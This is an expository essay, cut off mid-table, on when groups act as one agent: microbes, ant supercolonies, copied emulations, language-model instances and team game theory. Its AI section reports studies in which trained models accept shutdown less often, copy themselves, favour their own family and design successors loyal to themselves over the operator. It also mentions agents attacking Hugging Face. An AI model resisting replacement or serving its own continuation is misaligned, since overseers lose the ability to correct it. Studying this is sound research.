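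Microbes can be useful to their host without having evolved to help it, if their ordinary waste products happen to be nutritious. Queller and Strassmann cite a study of zebrafish in which a model based on chance arrivals and losses explained much of the makeup of the gut community. The model fit well at every age, though older fish showed some signs of selecting their microbes. Such a community might be more like a forest than an ant colony.

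Supporters of the holobiont view can appeal to the 2009 definition. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* emphasises that this definition does not depend on how an organism's parts are inherited. Queller and Strassmann's own squid example seems to support this reading. They reply that if host and microbes are not transmitted together, supporters need to identify another powerful mechanism that suppresses conflict. Perhaps the host could control its microbes, but microbes evolve much faster than animals. Even if the host succeeded, the microbes might be more like captives than parts of an organism.

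### Ant supercolonies

Ant supercolonies are a harder case because their members are similar, like those of a fraternal organism, but nestmates are hardly related. A supercolony is a network of nests that ants move freely between, and each nest usually has many queens. The best-known examples belong to the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, which people have accidentally carried from South America to several other continents.

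Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected Argentine ants from 33 places along about 6,000 km of European coast (*Evolution of supercolonies*, 2002). They put two workers at a time into a small vial for ten minutes. The ants belonged to two supercolonies, the smaller of which occupied three sites in eastern Spain. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart they had lived. When ants from different supercolonies met, 235 of 241 trials ended in a death. Ants from different supercolonies still fought after 18 months in the laboratory, by which time new workers had replaced all the original ones.

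In *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) measured relatedness in ten populations, four of them native. Across the five populations where they used the most genetic markers, relatedness between nestmates averaged 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relatedness would be about this low in a nest where 81 unrelated queens produced equal shares of the workers.

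Relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. At Boca in Buenos Aires, nestmates had a relatedness of 0.39 compared with all the ants sampled there, which belonged to at least three supercolonies, but zero compared with other members of their own supercolony. The right comparison depends on which groups compete. If nests within a supercolony compete mainly with each other, kin selection does not favour helping nestmates. If whole supercolonies compete for territory, a worker that helps a nestmate can still promote its own genes over those of rivals.

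#### Commitment or failure to recognise outsiders

Giraud and colleagues attribute the peace within a supercolony to a breakdown in recognition, so it may not come from commitment to the supercolony. Ants from distant nests of the same supercolony tapped each other with their antennae an average of 9.1 times in ten minutes, compared with 9.4 for nestmates. Ants usually inspect strangers more than nestmates, so these workers apparently could not tell them apart. Ants from different supercolonies do fight, so they can still recognise some outsiders.

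Nestmates of another invasive species, the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, have a relatedness of only 0.02, according to *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants*, and nests within a population do not fight. *The introduction history of invasive garden ants in Europe* reports that ants from Seva, Spain, tolerated ants from Budapest and from Volterra, Italy, but the Budapest and Volterra ants fought each other. This pattern makes sense if ants tolerate any stranger that smells similar enough, since the Seva ants could smell close enough to both of the other populations while those two smell too different from each other. Shared commitment to one group would not produce it, because all three populations would be on the same side.

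An ant that cannot identify outsiders may help everyone it meets, just as a fully committed ant would. Distinguishing the two requires seeing how each behaves when it can tell kin from non-kin. D'Ettorre (2022), in *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies*, mentions evidence that ant larvae can use chemical cues on eggs to avoid eating kin. This suggests that some apparent impartiality in ants comes from a lack of information, although larvae may not be a good guide to workers.

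#### Whether supercolonies can last

If nestmates are unrelated, mutations that make ants selfish should spread within the supercolony. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that competition between supercolonies can slow this, because those with many selfish members may lose. Native supercolonies are 25 to 500 metres across, and some have rivals 13 metres away. In Europe, where one supercolony stretches for thousands of kilometres, most nests are far from any rival.

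D'Ettorre gives other reasons why cooperation might persist. Supercolonies begin as families, and some contain local groups of relatives. Young workers may also care for close kin before ants mix between nests, in which case samples of adult workers understate how much kinship matters. The age of the European supercolony is weak evidence of stability, because Argentine ants arrived in Europe only about a century ago. Workers may still have habits of helping that evolved when their ancestors lived among closer relatives.

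Ants in the Italian and Spanish parts of the main European supercolony cannot work together, though Giraud and colleagues call it the largest cooperative unit on record. Pedersen and colleagues define a supercolony as a colony too large for its distant nests to cooperate directly. Queller and Strassmann classify groups by how much cooperation and conflict they have. The supercolony's distant nests have little of either, which makes the whole more like a simple group than an organism.

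### Whether such groups need kinship to arise

Even if the definition of an organism does not require kinship, most organisms made of many individuals may have needed it to evolve. Evidence from insects supports this, because permanent worker castes apparently arose only in families whose queen had mated once. Supercolonies are consistent with this pattern because they also begin as families.

Kinship matters even inside egalitarian organisms. Queller classes the mitochondria within a cell as a fraternal group, although their partnership with the nucleus is egalitarian. Because these mitochondria normally come from one parent, they are close relatives and have less to gain by competing. *Buchnera* bacteria are also closely related to one another, because only a few pass through each egg. Queller and Strassmann think egalitarian organisms are rare, even though cooperation between species is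 common.

The objection is therefore right about most known cases, but kinship cannot explain why mitochondria cooperate with an unrelated nucleus. Joint transmission explains much of that cooperation. Like kinship in an insect colony, it makes a part's genetic success depend on the success of the whole, so the slides group the two under "common reproduction".

Kinship may also not be enough to complete the process. In *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, Birch (2012) points to the problem of redundancy. When a colony has far more workers than a task needs, one worker's absence makes almost no difference. The benefit *b* in Hamilton's rule is then close to zero, so even a clone would gain little by helping. Birch suggests that coercion solves this problem, and that kin selection can favour the coercion.

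All this evidence concerns groups that natural selection produced. Queller and Strassmann compare such groups to a ship repaired with a tent for a sail and a plough for a rudder. The repairers deliberately make the parts serve the ship, whereas natural selection does not aim to reconcile the interests of unrelated partners. The rarity of egalitarian organisms in nature is therefore only weak evidence about what someone could achieve by choosing or designing the members of a group.

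## Copied minds that would die for each other's aims

Someone who could copy minds could choose the members of a group far more freely than evolution does. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what might happen if engineers learned to scan human brains and run them as software. The resulting programs, called emulations, would think and work much as the scanned people did, but anyone with enough computers could save, copy or delete them.

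Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and adds that the specific basis of this willingness "is not essential". This is close to premise 2, that full commitment to a common goal is enough to make a group a superorganism. But his groups still have a common source, since nearly all the advantages he describes depend on copying. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala allow the members to be scans of many different people.

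### What a group gains by copying and deleting its members

The simplest gain comes from using a mind only at its peak. Suppose an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day at half its peak rate and sleeps or relaxes the rest of the day. It does the equivalent of four hours of peak work. If its owner instead saves it at its peak, starts a fresh copy for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards, the same computer does 24 hours of peak work a day, six times as much. Shulman expects a severalfold gain from this method for tasks that take less than about an hour.

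Deletion also makes it possible to experiment on minds. A group could teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could do the same with software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

Copying also makes motives easier to trust. The group could exhaustively test one saved mind, by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software, and every copy would start with the tested motives. Experience might later change a copy's values, but members of a superorganism could prevent this by consenting to be deleted after a limited time.

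Shulman argues that competition would favour such groups. If emulations earn more than their computers cost to rent, owners will make more copies until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Suppose wages and rent are then both 10 a day. A lineage that does 20% more work on the same computer can pay 12, so it can outbid emulations that can pay only 10 and take their computers. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, countries that banned such groups might fall behind those that allowed them.

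This argument shows that competition favours deletion, but not that it favours emulations that consent to it. An owner who controls the hardware can also delete emulations that want to live. Shulman notes that self-concerned emulations would rather escape, so an unwilling workforce needs guarding. The market selects for commitment if guarding costs more than finding willing minds, but if it costs less, most of the workforce could be captive.

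### Whether selection would leave only one mind

A simple model shows how selection could eliminate variety. Each policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a score *S* for how well it competes, and its share of the population is proportional to *e*^(β*S*), where β is the strength of selection. If two policies score 1 and 0.9, the better one is 2.7 times as common when β is 10 and about 22,000 times as common when β is 100.

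The model assumes fixed scores, but in nature they often depend on who else is around. For example, a predator that hunts too well runs short of prey. Selection can then maintain a mix of types, and stronger selection may only make the mix more stable. A single mind would take over if some advantage, perhaps greater intelligence, let it beat every possible set of rivals. It could then fill each niche with specialised sub-minds that owned nothing and could not set their own goals.

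All of this is speculative, but such a system would stay unified mostly through central control. If the central mind can rewrite any part whose values drift, it does not need that part to be committed to the common goal. Distance would weaken this control, because a remote part has more time to develop its own aims before a correction arrives.

### A war that only one side can afford

Shulman imagines two armed powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each self-concerned attacker therefore faces a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism loses only copies that it can replace. If a superorganism starts with ten million members and one million survive, it needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings to recover. With a doubling time of two weeks, it returns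 to full size within seven weeks and also has its rival's resources.

Deterrence would therefore fail against the superorganisms, and it might then fail against the self-concerned power too. If its inhabitants expect an attack, they face certain death by waiting and a 90% chance of death by striking first.

The example assumes that the survivors can replace whatever the dead knew and that the shared aim makes conquest worthwhile. Emulations fully committed to preserving every existing mind would not start the war, however little each cared about itself.

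### Rule by one lineage and treaties between several

A group that can produce any number of officials with the same tested values has little reason to fear mutiny. Shulman describes an army, civil service and police force staffed by billions of copies of one saved mind, each replaced by a fresh copy before its views drift. There might be as many of these copies as other residents. They could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but they could also keep a totalitarian state in power permanently. Emulations would make it easier for one lineage to impose its values, good or bad, on the world.

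The same abilities could help rivals keep agreements. Suppose two states, each governed by copies of a different mind, agree not to develop a dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, each able to raise the alarm independently. A program whose code is open to everyone would protect the inspectors from tampering. The inspectors could be limited to short, public messages, which leave little room for secret codes. Regularly restoring them to a saved version would erase what they had learned, so a state could admit them without giving away its secrets.

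Shulman hopes such treaties could restrain a contest in which lineages make ever riskier changes to their own minds to keep up. Each side needs its own inspectors because the other side's copies are loyal to their own state, so the inspectors are not all committed to a common goal.

### From copying to commitment

A copy inherits the original's goals. If these are self-referring, like "that I survive", copies will compete for computers as strangers would.

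Genetic clones can escape this problem because natural selection over many generations can favour helping clone-mates. Human brains evolved among relatives who, apart from identical twins, were rarely related by more than one half. An emulation would start with motives shaped by that history, even if a million exact copies of it were running.

Shulman suggests that some people's views about survival could fill the gap. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than personal identity. Psychological connection, in his sense, includes direct links, such as remembering an experience, and overlapping chains of such links. Someone who agrees may be willing to enter a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards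 the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that she dies.

Shulman concedes that the survey question covers a person's future selves but not copies that branch off alongside her. Suppose engineers save a mind on Monday night, run a copy through Tuesday, delete that copy, and start a second one from Monday's save. The second copy remembers nothing of Tuesday. Shulman thinks the first might regard its deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. That is plausible for one lost day, but a copy that had run for ten years would lose far more.

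On Parfit's view, each copy's goal becomes roughly "that a mind like this one continues". Two fresh copies can share this goal because it refers to a kind of mind, not to either copy. As their experiences diverge, each comes to care about a slightly different kind of mind. Similarity then works somewhat like relatedness in Hamilton's rule, except that it declines with time apart. Short lives would therefore keep the goal shared as well as keep values stable.

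Shulman's other example is a soldier who would die for her country. He suggests she might be willing to die a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. She needs no unusual view of survival, because every copy is loyal to the same country. But she was loyal before anyone copied her. A hundred million different people with the same loyalty would be equally committed, although checking everyone's loyalty would take much longer.

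Even a selfish mind might have a reason to make its copies unselfish. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. If B could give up 1 unit of something so that C gained 3, A would want B to do it, since the total rises by 2. A selfish B would refuse. So A benefits from changing its own motives before it splits, if it knows how. Shulman speculates that experiments on copies would reveal the methods.

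These replies make fully committed groups of copies plausible, but copying alone doesn't produce the commitment in any of them. Shulman's groups depend on which minds their makers select and how the makers alter those minds, and copying then preserves the commitment and makes it easy to reproduce.

### Whether instances of one language model treat each other as themselves

Companies already run many exact copies of AI systems. A language model produces text by calculating with billions of stored numbers, called weights. Its running instances share these weights, but each has its own instructions and context, meaning the conversation and documents it has received so far.

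In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argued that developers who trained a generally intelligent system would have strong incentives to copy it many times. He expected a collective of these copies to be less goal-directed than one system of equal ability, because its members might have different goals. *The Pando Problem* raises the possibility that similar models could coordinate without communicating, if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

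Instances often cannot recognise each other's writing. In tests described in *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models wrote a text. Their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and only four or five ever named themselves as the author. Earlier results conflict. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to recognise one's own text, while Davidson and colleagues found that models simply chose whichever answer seemed best.

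Models can still favour the work of related models. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compares four models as judges of how well AI agents handled customer complaints. Every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family, though GPT-5's advantage was much smaller than the others'. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mentions a possible explanation that doesn't involve loyalty, which is that models prefer text they find easy to predict.

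#### Helping and deferring to the same family

A model doesn't have to recognise which model it is dealing with if it is told. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave five models this information and observed how they treated the other model in seven settings. In one, an agent had just enough computing time to finish its own jobs, and a second agent that joined the queue could make no progress unless the first gave way. In another, an agent could comfort a subagent whose work a reviewer had insulted.

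Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models in their own families than for those in other families, while Grok 4.3 showed less. So sharing weights does not bias all models in the same direction. Averaged across settings, the gap between own and other families was at most 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues do not know what causes the bias, and they say it is unclear whether such regard explains the cooperation among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

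In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models defer to their peers. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The table shows the share of trials in which a model abandoned its own answer for the peers' answer.

| Label on the peers | Same group as the model | Other group |
|---|---:|---:|
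| No label | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Arbitrary colour group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models deferred more to peers of the same family, but the increase was not statistically significant until Soffer and colleagues excluded one unusually conformist model. Assigning a model to an arbitrary "Group Blue" increased its deference to other members as much as a shared family did, so the family effect may have little to do with a common origin. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate of deference without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group differences disappeared.

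#### Playing a game against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round game with two players. In each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. Each contributed point returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a player scores more by keeping it, but if both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

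In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Half the time, the experimenters falsely told each model that it was playing itself. The rest of the time, they told it that it was playing "another AI agent". When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, being told they were playing themselves made the four models contribute between 0.4 and 2.8 points less per round on average. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it made them contribute between 2.0 and 3.3 points more.

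These effects depended a lot on the wording. In a second study, which rephrased the instructions and didn't repeat the opponent's name each round, the average changes for the same pairings were all below 0.7 points and differed in direction between models. A third study had four real instances of one model play together. When told this, Sonnet 4 prompted to act collectively contributed up to 2.5 points more, and Qwen3 prompted to act selfishly showed a similar increase. Llama 4 prompted to act selfishly contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

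Long and Teplica suspect that the models were reasoning about an opponent with abilities like their own. Such a model might cooperate because it expects its copy to cooperate too, or hold back because it expects its copy to cheat. Neither response requires a common goal. The instructions gave each player the goal "maximise your own payoff", which refers to the player itself.

### Training models to identify with a group

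Shared weights do not reliably make instances loyal to each other, but training can change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five descriptions of what "I" refers to. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it ends, but did not mention preferences or what the model should do.

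They then described an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked the model whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether the model would approve being shut down and having its parameters deleted if a substitute took over its work. The percentages are averages over the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Copy "is me" | Accepts replacement by copy | Accepts replacement by unrelated model |
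|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No such training | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| This running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 |

The untrained models almost never regarded a copy as themselves, and they accepted replacement by a copy slightly less often than by a stranger. After training, a model that identified with something its copy also had became more willing to be replaced by the copy. This resembles the shift Shulman hoped to get from Parfit's view, and the training used only a set of statements about identity.

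After the training, models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences also approved making an extra copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, up from 15% before it, although the copy had no practical use. Hao and Ho also asked how the models would configure a more capable successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it their own continuation, rather than have it follow the operator, 43% to 48% of the time. A group of such models might well share a goal, but it would be their own continuation. All of these results are answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and no model had to give up anything.

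*Collective Identity*, a post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, proposes making AI systems easier to correct by teaching the model to see itself as part of a human-AI system, with no separate values to defend. Its example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. On one reading, he values his comrades' lives above his own. On the other, the troop is the agent and sacrifices one of its parts. Premise 1 fits the first reading, in which an individual ranks outcomes by the common goal. In the second, the individual has no ranking of its own. The soldier behaves the same way in both cases, so his behaviour cannot show which reading is right.

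The post offers no training plan, and its proposal would unite an AI with a human rather than with its own copies. Hao and Ho's models became more likely to resist losing whatever they had learned to identify with. This suggests that a model trained to identify with a human–AI team might resist if its developers decided to break up the team or replace the AI.

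## Teams with identical payoffs that still fail to act as one

It is hard to find out whether an ant or a language model is fully committed to its group's goal. Game theorists avoid this problem by stipulating what the players want. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff as each other in each outcome. A payoff includes everything a player cares about, so the players are fully committed to a common goal by definition, whether or not they are related. If full commitment makes a group one agent, such a team should do as well as a single agent making all its moves.

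### Two buttons

Two agents sit in separate rooms and cannot talk. Each has a left and a right button, and both score 1 if they press the same side and 0 if they don't. If each presses at random, they match half the time and average 0.5. One agent who controlled both sets of buttons would score 1 every time.

Neither agent can fix this alone. If A expects B to press at random, left and right each give A an average of 0.5, so pressing at random is a best response, and the same is true of B. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if every player is making a best response to the others. This game has three: both left, both right and both at random.

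People often beat chance in such games because some options stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Players choosing at random would win 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. What stands out depends on culture and on how the options are presented, so two agents with the same goal may still find different options obvious.

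### Hi-Lo

In the game called Hi-Lo, one way of matching is better than the other. The table shows the payoff that both players receive.

| | B presses High | B presses Low |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A presses High** | 10 | 0 |
| **A presses Low** | 0 | 1 |

Both agents prefer High–High, but best-response reasoning does not necessarily lead them to it. Suppose A expects B to press Low. Then Low gives A 1 and High gives 0, so A presses Low. If B expects that, B presses Low too. Both expectations are correct and both agents are making a best response, so Low–Low is also a Nash equilibrium. More generally, if A thinks B will press High with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for High and 1 − *p* for Low, so A should press High if *p* is more than 1/11. The payoffs alone don't guarantee that A will assign even this small probability, because what B does depends on what B expects of A.

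Nearly everyone who plays Hi-Lo in experiments chooses High. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that the usual explanations do not show why this is rational. One explanation is that A has no evidence about B, so A should assume B is equally likely to press either button, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 0.5. But if that reasoning is sound, B will use it too and will certainly press High, which contradicts A's assumption of even odds. Another proposal adds a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This rule gives the right answer but does not explain it, and John Harsanyi, one of the two economists who proposed it, later abandoned it.

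Making the players care more about each other does not help either. Their payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of the two is the same number, and the payoff table stays the same however much weight each player gives to the other's payoff.

An example from Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, shows what full commitment does achieve. Two players can each cooperate or defect. They get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. Now suppose that each player cares only about their average payoff:

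| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A cooperates** | 8 | 5 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 6 |

A player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers the average payoff from 6 to 5. Full commitment has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a form of Hi-Lo, in which two committed players can still both defect if each expects the other to.

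### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo by asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" In Gold and Sugden's version, a player reasons roughly as follows:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. We all know that each of us thinks of the group as a single agent.
3. We all know that each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
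4. We all know that one combination of actions gives a higher payoff than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

"We all know" here means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on (common knowledge). In Hi-Lo the best combination is High–High, so each player presses High.

The third step contains the common goal, but the second adds something a common goal does not supply. Two players can agree completely about which outcome is best and still end up at Low–Low if each considers only how to respond to the other. So full commitment to a common goal does not guarantee that a group is a single agent. Requiring members to reason as a team could repair the argument, but would make it nearly circular, since each member would have to think of the group as one agent before the group could count as one.

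Philosophers disagree about whether this "we" is basic. Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, connect Bacharach's theory to a distinction between reasoning in an "I-mode" and in a "we-mode". Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, says Ludwig thinks an account in terms of individuals could capture the we-mode. Even if Ludwig is right, those individuals would need more than a shared preference to act as one, because players in Hi-Lo already have that and can still fail to coordinate.

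There is also disagreement about when people reason this way. For Bacharach it depends on how someone sees the situation, which they do not choose. He expected Hi-Lo to prompt people to think as "we" more reliably than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. A team reasoner may then have to allow for partners who don't. In Gold and Sugden's example, suppose each player thinks as a team member with probability ω and otherwise selfishly defects. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected average payoff is

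8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²

This is more than the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above one half. With fewer team reasoners than that, even players who care only about the group should defect.

Sugden thinks people reason as a team only when they have some assurance that the others will too. In his later work, a convention can count as a team's solution if it gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. Gold and Colman point out that Low–Low meets this condition in Hi-Lo. It gives each player 1, while a player alone can guarantee an average of at most 10/11, by pressing High one time in eleven.

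Team reasoning does not determine which button to press in the two-button game. Left–left and right–right are equally good, so no combination is uniquely best and the fourth step fails. Even perfect team reasoners would need some other way to choose a side.

### Agreeing beforehand or running the same program

An obvious reply is that real teams can coordinate their choices in advance. Two agents who agree to always press left will score 1 every time, and two who agree on High will get 10.

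Full commitment makes these agreements easier to trust. Gold and Colman describe the economist Robert Aumann's worry about promises between hunters. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 each. If one hunts hares instead, he gets 8 and his partner gets nothing, and if both hunt hares they get 7 each. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hares still wants his partner to go after the stag. He would therefore promise to hunt the stag whatever he planned to do, so his partner learns nothing from the promise. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, an agent who plans to press Low wants its partner to press Low too, so it has no reason to promise High.

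Identical programs may not need to communicate to match in the two-button game, because two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness will press the same button. But this is a problem when they need to do different things. Two identical robots that have to leave by different doors will always choose the same door, whereas robots choosing at random would succeed half the time. The identical robots can agree that the one with the lower serial number goes left, but that relies on a difference that both know about.

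Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with copies of 13 language models. They told each copy that its counterparts ran the same model, gave it a table of payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round without messages. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 meant matching the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, such as pressing at random in the two-button game.

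Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games, and Gemini reached the best outcome in five of the seven game types. The smaller open-weight models usually did well when both players gained by matching. When the players had to choose different actions, several of these models scored below −0.5, far worse than choosing at random. Sinishaw and colleagues think the copies tended to choose the same action because they had the same information and nothing to break the tie.

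The open-weight models did worse in games with four to six agents. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two commercial models in these games because of the cost. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the open-weight models fell below the equilibrium in most types of game. Knowing that everyone runs the same program therefore did little to help these models in larger groups, though the strongest models might do better.

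Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family match more often, because their answers vary less. Longer reasoning did not improve matching. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list, which works only if the other player sees the list in the same order.

### When each agent knows something different

Agents that have agreed on a plan can still fail if they receive different information. Suppose each of two agents sees a random bit, 0 or 1, that the other cannot see. Both must then press button 0 if the bits are equal and button 1 if they differ. They score 1 if both press the right button and 0 otherwise.

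The right button is 0 when the two agents' bits match and 1 when they differ. Whatever A sees, B's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A cannot infer the right button from its own bit, and any rule it follows will be right half the time. The team succeeds only when both agents are right, so it cannot succeed more than half the time. It can reach that limit if both agents agree to always press 0.

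No better agreement exists, however long the agents discuss it beforehand. Running identical programs does not help either, because A can work out what B would press for each bit but doesn't know which bit B has. If the agents can send each other their bits before pressing, they succeed every time.

A single agent who saw only one of the bits would also be right only half the time, but the team has both bits, split between its members. Messages can solve this, but they often use up resources. In the example of two robots pushing a box together, communication takes time that the robots could spend pushing.

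### Partial information and separate information

A single agent with partial information can remember everything it has seen, work out how likely each possible situation is, and choose the best action. A team whose members see different things cannot do this, because no member has seen everything the team has seen. Each member must also allow for what the others may have seen and how they would respond to it.

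Computer scientists call a problem of the first kind a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of that state, and its action affects both its reward and the next state. In a decentralised POMDP, several agents each receive their own observations and choose their own actions, but they share a single reward that depends on all their actions. With one agent, this is an ordinary POMDP. The shared reward amounts to full commitment to a common goal. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might receive.

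A small example shows how much separation matters. Suppose each agent sees a bit and presses one of two buttons in each of five rounds. An agent could have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories of bits, and its policy must assign a button to each.

- **One agent** can plan by checking the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of bits and presses.
- **Two agents who share every bit** can plan as one agent would, with 16⁵ sequences, or about a million.
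- **Two agents who share nothing** have 2⁶² possible policies each, which makes 2¹²⁴ pairs, or about 2 × 10³⁷.

Two separate agents cannot plan for one history at a time, because A's best press after one history depends on what B would do after every history B might have. Clever methods avoid checking every pair of policies, but Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the difficulty doesn't go away in general. (A journal version of their work appeared in 2002.) For tasks with a limited number of steps, they compare the following cases:

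| Who acts | Complexity class | Worst-case time to find the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial in the size of the problem |
| One agent with partial information | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate information | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential, and provably not polynomial |

The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares and a set of tiles, only some of which may lie next to each other. Each of two agents learns the position of one random square, which takes 20 bits, and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. The top left corner must also have a particular tile. A single agent that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles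 that suit them. Because each agent sees only one position, the team can be sure of never losing a point only if the agents have agreed on a valid tiling of all 1,048,576 squares before they start.

This is a problem for the reply that agents can agree on a policy beforehand. Even a planner who knows the whole task and writes both agents' policies may have no practical way to find the best pair. Bernstein and colleagues show that for three or more agents, the problem is equally hard even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. Such a team collectively has all the relevant information but still can't easily find the best way to use it. These are worst-case results, though, and many tasks are much easier.

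Separate information does not by itself show that a team is more than one agent, since the parts of an animal's brain do not share everything they detect. If both players in the exclusive-or game always press 0, they do as well as any single planner could arrange without letting them communicate, and one utility function explains their behaviour once we allow for that limit. This reasoning does not apply to a pair stuck on Low–Low in Hi-Lo, because only their expectations of each other stop them from getting 10.

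### How developers train separate agents

Developers can let agents share information during training even if the agents will have to act separately later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant way to train cooperative teams. In many versions, a program called a critic receives the full state and every agent's action, and estimates how well the team will do. The agents use these estimates to improve their policies. Once training ends, developers discard the critic, and each agent acts only on its own observations and any messages the system allows.

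This kind of training works like an agreement made beforehand. In the exclusive-or game, a critic that sees both bits could score every press correctly, but neither agent would see the other's bit after training. The best they could learn is a convention such as always pressing 0, which still fails half the time. *ACPO* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that keep using a joint policy after training, so one program receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. That would solve the game, but *ACPO* notes that central control is impractical for many real systems, such as power grids.

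Good results on standard tests do not show that trained teams have overcome the problem of separate information. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 tasks from widely used benchmarks, with and without a memory of earlier observations. Memory reliably improved performance in only 16. In the rest, agents that reacted only to what they could currently see did about as well, so those tasks may not require agents to infer much from past observations.

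Some of those tasks may need memory even though the training methods failed to exploit it. One was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Tessera and colleagues found no reliable benefit from memory there, but they attribute this to the methods they tested. Separate information clearly mattered in another task, where a stationary "speaker" knows where a "listener" should go and can send it only short messages. Memory helped, and the speaker's past behaviour strongly influenced what the listener did next.

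Agents trained together often rely on arbitrary conventions, and Tessera and colleagues note that these can fail with an unfamiliar partner. A newcomer may receive the same reward as the rest of the team and still do the wrong thing, because it didn't train with them and learned a different convention.

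## Committees whose members agree on the aim

Even people who share a goal and have heard the same evidence can disagree about the facts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and all three want only the correct verdict. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached its terms, and not otherwise. After a full discussion, the judges answer as follows:

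| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
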